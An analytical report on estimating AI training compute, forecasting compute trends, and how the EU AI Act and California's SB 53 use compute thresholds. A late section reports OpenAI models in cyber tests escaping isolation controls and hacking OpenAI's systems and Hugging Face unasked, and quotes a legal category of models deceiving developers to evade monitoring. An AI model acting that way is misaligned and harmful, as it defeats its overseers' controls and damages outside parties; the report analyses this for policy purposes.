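*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* did this for the smaller of DeepMind's two versions, which trained for three days. DeepMind's paper reported 4.9 million practice games and about 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. Assuming an average game of 211 moves:

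4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

At four TPUs per machine, the total is 6,380 TPUs. Renting them at the March 2018 price of $6.50 per TPU-hour would have cost about $3 million. The cost estimate is less reliable than the chip count because that price was for a unit of four second-generation chips, and DeepMind probably used first-generation chips for these games.

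For the larger version, which trained for 40 days, an outsider could avoid the question of chips by counting operations. The layers described in DeepMind's paper imply about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to evaluate one board position, and the program evaluated 1,600 positions per move. Again assuming 211 moves per game:

3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations × 1,600 positions × 211 moves × 29 million games ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ operations

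This is about twice the figure implied by OpenAI's trend, so the two agree within OpenAI's stated margin. Nearly all of the compute went into playing games. DeepMind adjusted the network's weights with 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, which adds about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2 percent. An analyst who counted only the GPUs used for those adjustments would have underestimated AlphaGo Zero's compute by a factor of about 500.

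A twofold error in this one point hardly affects the trend. Over 61 months, it changes the number of doublings from about 18 to 19 and the doubling time by about five days. Leaving the point out can matter more. Without DeepMind's game-playing programs, the largest worked example in OpenAI's appendix is Google's translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. A line from AlexNet to that system has a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. But an observer in October 2017 who took that figure as the current record would have calculated a doubling time of 4.4 months, because the record would have appeared unchanged for a year.

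The translation figure is partly a guess. Google's production system used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in the paper but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate by the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100), or about 32.

### How later data changed the trend

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated the trend with more models and four more years of data.

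| Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: 31 models, 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: 93 models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: 7 very large models, 2015–2017 | 3.0 months | 16-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: 19 very large models, 2015–2022 | 10.7 months | 2.2-fold |

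The new dataset gave nearly the same growth rate as OpenAI's analysis for the years OpenAI had studied, so the disagreement came from the later years, not from OpenAI's arithmetic. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the dataset, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much again. No model in the dataset exceeded AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. These programs made growth look very steep in OpenAI's analysis because they came at the end of its period, but they make growth look shallow in the longer series of very large models because they come early in it.

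Leaving out the two programs did not change the median growth rate in the fit to all models, though it greatly reduced the scatter. The risk of misjudging the trend is greatest for anyone who tracks only the record-setting models. The largest model of late 2021 used about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the record doubled only about every 24 months over those four years.

*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, raised the same objection while the record still stood. A calculation in the comments put the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 12 agents that each trained for 44 days on 32 TPU v3 boards. That is about as much as AlphaGo Zero used, but two more years of the old trend would have meant 130 times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

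The record would also look flat if developers had stopped disclosing. That probably didn't happen here, because companies that trained much larger models in 2018 or 2019 would have had until 2022 to mention them. An observer in 2019 couldn't have known whether developers had stopped disclosing.

By then, forecasters had already used the steep trend. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a doubling time of 3.5 months and argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable. At that rate, compute grows a thousandfold in 35 months. At 5.7 months per doubling, the same growth takes 57 months, so if money runs out after a thousandfold increase, it runs out almost two years later.

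### Forecasts of models above 10²⁶ FLOP

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If the count grew from two to 81 at a constant percentage rate, it would reach about 11 at the end of 2026, though growth could well be faster at the start. Five weeks later, Epoch forecast around 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

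Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because the database they used lagged behind new releases. Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models with known compute had grown 18 percent a year since 2010 but had fallen slightly since 2021. In its aggressive scenario, it attributed the whole decline to reporting lag and used the 25 percent growth rate up to 2021. This assumption accounts for much of the difference between its 2030 forecasts of 162 notable models in the median scenario and 310 in the aggressive one.

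Epoch also tested how much models with undisclosed compute would affect its forecast. It had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. Counting all 70 would raise the extrapolated total for 2030 only from 140 to 155. This suggests that missing figures have little effect on the forecast number of models, but they may have more effect on the number above a high threshold, because the developers with the largest models are among those that disclose least.

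As of December 2026, there appears to be no public count to compare with these forecasts. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's median forecast rose from 10 models at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, an increase of 20. Epoch counts models that share a pretraining run only once, and if Vladimir Nesov's guesses about the exceptions are right, Anthropic may have contributed only two or three. The other 17 or 18 would have to come from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, the Chinese laboratories and other developers. That is possible, especially if Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but the median now looks high.

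If outsiders had overestimated the compute of every frontier model threefold, the true model count would be almost nine months behind the forecast, because compute growing 4.6-fold a year takes that long to triple. On Epoch's median path, the count would be about 14 models instead of 30, which is still within Epoch's range of scenarios.

Two of Epoch's assumptions have held up less well. One was that the largest models at any time would probably be publicly known. But Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心, and OpenAI's include one from November. Outsiders learned of these models only because the companies published the charts, and still don't know how much compute the models used.

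Epoch also assumed that developers would keep making their largest runs larger. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its training compute would. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can use such a gain to build stronger models or to save money, and the number of models above the threshold depends on which they choose.

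### Forecasting from capabilities instead

Forecasters who care mainly about what AI will be able to do could ignore hidden hardware and extrapolate measured capabilities. Ho and colleagues built a capability index from 1,324 benchmark scores of 179 models without using compute data. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this index, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended to October 2028, the trend implies that models will be able to do tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

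Errors in chip counts can't affect that forecast, but it has its own disclosure lag because outsiders can benchmark only released models. According to Epoch AI, its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, keeping a model internal for four months puts the public record about 5 points behind.

The trend in capabilities can also change suddenly. For non-reasoning models, the index rose by only 6 points a year. A forecast that extended that rate from September 2024 would have been 16 points too low two years later. Better data on chips might not have prevented this mistake, because the faster growth came from a new way of training and using models.

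Compute data would help more with a change that became visible in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's pretraining loss for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organization METR, found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

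A shrinking lag between training and release can't explain this. To make progress look 7.1 times as fast, the lag would have had to shrink by 6.1 years per year, or more than four and a half years between February and November. The remaining explanations involve measurement, research and compute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the test set is small. If the curve is right, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

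gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration is mostly catching up. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. The alternative is that research itself has become faster, perhaps because AI does more of it.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. The loss will fall by about 0.31 over the next two years if the new rate continues, but by about 0.04 if OpenAI has finished catching up and the old rate returns. Outsiders could tell much more easily which explanation is right if OpenAI published the training compute of each model, since a catch-up would appear as a jump in compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend. That information becomes important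 when the trend changes.

### Forecasting from spending

Spending is easier to observe than chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year.

These figures are little help in forecasting the size of a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40 percent utilization. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run would cost $140 million, or about a third of a percent of what Anthropic now spends in a year. The company could make its largest run ten times larger, or keep it the same size, without much effect on its total spending.

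Spending and chip sales are much better for forecasting totals. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and that the record for a single data center doubles every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. These figures do not determine how much work the chips can do. Epoch finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

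The world's total compute also limits how long the leading companies can outgrow everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. If the three companies started at 25 percent and the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all the world's compute in about three years if theirs grew fourfold a year, or in seven and a half years if it grew threefold.

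Hidden chips make little difference to these dates, which depend far more on whether the companies' compute grows threefold or fourfold a year. Epoch estimates that the chip designers missing from its data would add at most 10 percent to the world total. Adding the full 10 percent would delay the limit by two to six months, and an error the size of the Trainium2 overestimate would move it by one to three months.

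## Laws with compute thresholds: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 place duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in SB 53. Both laws rely on the developer's own calculation rather than outside estimates, and regulators mostly learn the result from the developer.

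### What the AI Act requires above 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Paul,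 Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists parameter count and dataset size among the criteria.

Under Article 52 of the act, the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that the model will meet it, whichever comes first. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the AI Office should often hear about a model before its training ends.

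The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and training time, and hand it over on request. The Commission can demand further information, test the model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's full enforcement powers take effect in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

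The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders could infer from a model's listing that it probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but not how much more.

### The Commission's two methods

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on estimating training compute. According to PPC Land, developers must add up all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that AI models produce).

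Developers can choose between a hardware-based method and an architecture-based one. These correspond to outsiders' hardware method and operation count, but developers can apply both methods much more accurately because they have the logs.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the result must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate, whichever method a developer picks. This is stricter than Epoch AI's database, where even a "Confident" estimate can be wrong by a factor of three. A developer that had to guess only the utilization could just meet the 30 percent limit, since the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 is within 25 percent of 0.4. A wrong guess about the number format would double or halve the result, but a developer should know which format its own model uses.

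Near the threshold, though, a 30 percent error matters. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ or above about 1.43 × 10²⁵ makes it certain which side of the threshold a model is on. Complex model designs add to the difficulty. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of the EU rules, finds that standardized methods are needed.

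### What SB 53 requires above 10²⁶ FLOP

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

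A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, even if it never releases the model. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

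SB 53 does not require a developer to tell anyone that a model has exceeded the compute threshold. Every transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, but no report has to include training compute. A developer that did include it could redact it as a trade secret, provided it kept the unredacted version for five years.

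California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and large developers normally send it a quarterly summary of the risks from using frontier models internally. But SB 53 gives the office no specific power to demand a FLOP total. If a developer calculates that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it files nothing about that model, and the state has no calculation to check. For training compute, the law so far relies mostly on trust, although *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its general approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government ways to verify what they report.

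Employees could still expose a false total. SB 53 adds protections for employees who report violations to the state's attorney general, but only for those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A chip engineer who knew how many accelerators the company had used on a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
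|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| What counts | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data and other work that improves the model | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Who calculates the total | The developer | The developer |
| Notice of crossing the line | Within two weeks | None |
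| Regulator's access to the total | On request | No specific power |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, and the maximum California penalty for one violation is less than 1 percent of that.

### Why the chip matters only to someone checking

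Neither law's definition mentions the type of chip, so a multiplication counts the same on an Nvidia GPU as on an unannounced accelerator. A 4-bit operation also counts as much as a 16-bit one.

An outsider who has to start from the hardware can't ignore the chip. Suppose Google trained a model with 120 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens:

6 × 120 billion parameters × 14 trillion tokens = 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

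This is just above the EU threshold. Now suppose an outsider learns from a leak that Google used 5,000 TPUs for 60 days, in BF16, but not which generation of TPU. Here is what the hardware method gives:

| Chip | Rated speed in BF16 (FLOP/s) | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 459 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| TPU v6e | 918 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
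| TPU v7 | 2,307 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

If the chips were v6e's, the true utilization was about 42 percent, so an outsider who guessed the chip correctly but assumed 40 percent would still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. If the outsider guessed v5p or v7 instead, the assumed utilization wouldn't change the result, because all the v5p estimates are below the threshold and all the v7 estimates are above it. The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest, even though Google has published the rated speeds of these chips. For an unannounced chip, an outsider would have no rated speed to calculate from.

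A developer can also get different results from the two methods. If Google had estimated its utilization at 40 percent, the hardware method would have given 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is within 30 percent of the operation count, so both figures meet the Commission's accuracy requirement. However, only the operation count is high enough to require Google to notify. The AI Office could ask for both calculations. To check the hardware calculation, it would need the chip's specifications, which it can demand even if they aren't public.

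### The US order that covered clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to addressing hidden hardware than either law. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. Developers also had to report when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 53, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

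A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days. At 40 percent utilization, it would take 29 days.

The owner had to report the cluster whatever chips it contained, so a company with a secret accelerator would have had to declare at least the site and its total speed. Outsiders struggle to learn whether hardware exists and how much of it is running, and this requirement addressed both. The model threshold addressed how much computation a given model used.

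The order's cluster rule set a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify a number format, so the limit works out at about 101,000 H100s in BF16 but only about 51,000 in FP8. The rule also missed smaller clusters that run for longer. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, 25,000 H100s can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days, although their combined peak speed is only about a quarter of the limit. Nor would the rule have required Google to report its first TPUs, even if all 100,000 had been in one building, because together they could do only 9.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than a tenth of the limit, and Google did not use them for training.

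President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May his administration also dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. Kumar and Manning write that these rules used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "controlled models".

### Why use compute at all

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds on the grounds that compute is linked to capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter and don't claim that it measures risk well. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would determine what precautions the developer should take. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

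The timing argument for compute thresholds is hard to rebut, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas no one can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The verification argument depends on who is checking. A regulator with a developer's logs can confirm the total compute, but someone with only public evidence often can't estimate it to within a factor of three, and the error can be far larger if the chip is secret.

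Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that compute thresholds as governments now use them are likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold soon singles out the wrong models. The regular updates that Heim and Koessler propose would help if that relationship changed steadily, but would help less if different kinds of training produced very different capabilities from the same amount of compute.

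That is the main argument of a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Some of the writers have a stake in these laws, because DeepMind's parent company trains models that the laws cover. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Since then, developers have found stages of training that add much more capability per FLOP than pretraining does.

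The article's best example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to the article, OpenAI probably built it on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent additional compute. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which uses no training compute. The evidence is clearer for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero because its developers published results during training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

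A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use another fifth of that amount for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, yet the model could be far more capable than the threshold's drafters expected at that level of compute.

Counting rules can also leave out compute when a model is made by distillation. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so it benefits from the teacher's training. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DistilBERT was a small model from 2019, so the ratio may not hold for today's models, but rules that count only the student's training run would miss most of the compute used to produce it.

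Compute used to generate synthetic data is a similar case. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. SB 53 does not mention it, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training and a quarter as much again for synthetic data, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Leaving out the synthetic data would put the model below the threshold.

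Even so, the writers don't want to abandon compute as a measure. They note that developers decide roughly how much to use in advance, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it allows comparisons between companies. They suggest researching better measures, combining compute with capability tests, and regulating some uses of AI or whole organizations instead of individual models. Their position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than their criticism suggests, because both would use compute to choose which models to examine. They differ mainly over how long it will remain a reliable way to do so.

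### Concealed compute and efficient models

A compute threshold can miss a powerful model because the developer hides the compute used or because the model needed little compute. These two failures look alike to outside observers but have different remedies.

Concealment here means training a model with more compute than the legal threshold and reporting a lower figure or none. Unannounced chips make this easier. A register of clusters, access to developers' logs, independent audits or whistleblower protection for more employees would help expose it. Most of the late-disclosed chips described so far predate these laws, and none is known to have been used to hide a model that crossed a threshold.

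The developer of an efficient model can honestly report all the compute it used and still fall below the threshold. A complete register of the world's chips would not change that. To cover such a model, regulators would have to lower the threshold or use a different measure.

The known cases are of this second kind. Anthropic says that some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If one of them took 5 × 10²⁵, Anthropic would have to notify the Commission, but SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but some duties, such as reporting incidents, would apply only to models above that threshold.

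Lowering a threshold is a temporary fix if efficiency keeps improving. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured with public methods, the same drop would take about three and a half years.

### Anthropic's advice and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. In June 2026, it instead recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal is aimed mainly at the US federal government, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It includes a review of the criteria at least once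 a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

In October a draft federal bill based on the proposal leaked. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the proposal into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His objection has some merit if the FLOP threshold is considered alone, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which many startups can afford. But Anthropic's published proposal exempts those startups until they also meet one of the financial tests.

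A threshold ten times lower would also cover only a little more than twice as many models. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

When McCandlish disclosed Claude's training compute in December, he cited a recent incident as a reason to lower the 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms the main facts. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that no one had told them to target. McCandlish argued that relying on the threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation, as IT之家 reported.

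SB 53 did not cover the hack, though the compute threshold may not be the reason. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". The phrase could refer to the models' compute or to the harm they did. McCandlish can't have checked the models' compute himself, since Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's training figures.

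The text of SB 53 suggests that the harm requirement would have been an obstacle at any FLOP number. A developer must report an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
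- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to provoke this

OpenAI's account mentions no deaths or injuries and no damage on that scale. Only the last description might fit, and lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the tests were designed to provoke such behavior. Even if the threshold were 10²⁵, OpenAI might have had nothing to report under the same four descriptions.

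Pho's article reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. This suggests that the compute threshold was not the only reason SB 53 missed the hack, because SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

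The incident therefore supports broader reporting rules more than a lower compute threshold. If OpenAI's models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, California would have needed both changes. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence for a lower compute threshold than the hack is. McCandlish expects a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than it would affect most other developers. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

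A limit could also be set on pretraining loss. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that laboratories stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress. Outsiders would also have to rely on the developer to report the loss accurately, as they do for compute.

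### Changes under way in the United States

California may change its rules soon. In November 2026 the state released recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. If the standards did apply to every developer, the compute threshold would matter much less. These are still proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating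 the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. One criterion is whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition.

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, outsiders could more easily tell whether the largest models exceed it. If they estimate a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure is between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. They can't tell whether the model exceeds California's present threshold, but the whole range is above 10²⁵. The doubtful cases would then be models estimated at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

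## Finding chips that nobody has declared

A regulator can ask a developer for logs only if it knows the developer's chips exist. Any search for undeclared chips has to be able to find in-house accelerators as well as Nvidia's, because Google's and Amazon's own chips are now a large share of the total.

### Following the components

A chip that is never sold still has to be manufactured. Today's leading accelerators need advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the few companies that supply them. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Their orders cover both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

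Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, also learn about a chip very early, before its owner announces anything. They can see much of a customer's design (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Experts could infer a chip's performance from the design or from a finished sample, so a foundry could work out roughly how fast the chip is.

Outsiders don't have the order books, so Epoch AI estimates them. It starts with its own figures for chip sales and shifts them back by eight to ten weeks, because suppliers use up the components before the finished chip ships. Then it calculates what went into each chip. For packaging, the formula is

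packaging wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of chips that survive packaging)

Finally, Epoch compares the totals for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon with its estimates of supply.

| Component | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | About 90% | About $3.5 billion worth |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | About 87% | About 83,000 wafers |
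| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | About 90% of supply |

An unknown accelerator would be part of the remainder in the last column. The remainder for logic wafers is too large to be informative, because phones, PCs and other products use the same wafers. The remainders for packaging and memory are much more useful, because almost all of that supply goes into AI chips.

The packaging remainder is about as large as Google's whole TPU program, which used an estimated 81,000 wafers in 2025, so it could include a second program of that size. Epoch gives more ordinary explanations, such as unused capacity and chips from designers it doesn't track. For example, the bank JP Morgan attributes 96,000 wafers to Broadcom, 15,000 more than the TPU estimate, and some of the difference may have gone into Meta's chips.

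The remainder did point to something real in the last quarter of 2024, when 36 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, worth $2.65 billion, went to none of the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China that December, which Epoch values at $1.3 to $1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that would be enough for 1.75 million of them, more than four times as many as Huawei made that year. Chip sales could not have revealed the stockpile because most of the chips it could supply had not been made yet.

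Epoch's method alone can't find an in-house chip because it starts from estimated sales. If Epoch underestimates the number of Google's TPUs, the uncounted ones end up in the remainder with everything else. Someone with the suppliers' customer records could separate them, but those records would not include chips from factories that don't cooperate or chips that don't use the scarce components. Google's first TPU used ordinary memory, so it would not have appeared in records of high-bandwidth memory.

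### The draft treaty's list of sellers

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and give each country 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it at least every 90 days.

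The draft would work well for new chips designed in-house, because monitoring would start where companies make the logic and memory. It would work less well for existing chips. To check that countries have declared them all, Scher and colleagues want several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. They name Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, Cerebras and Groq, along with server makers such as Dell, but not Google, Amazon or Broadcom.

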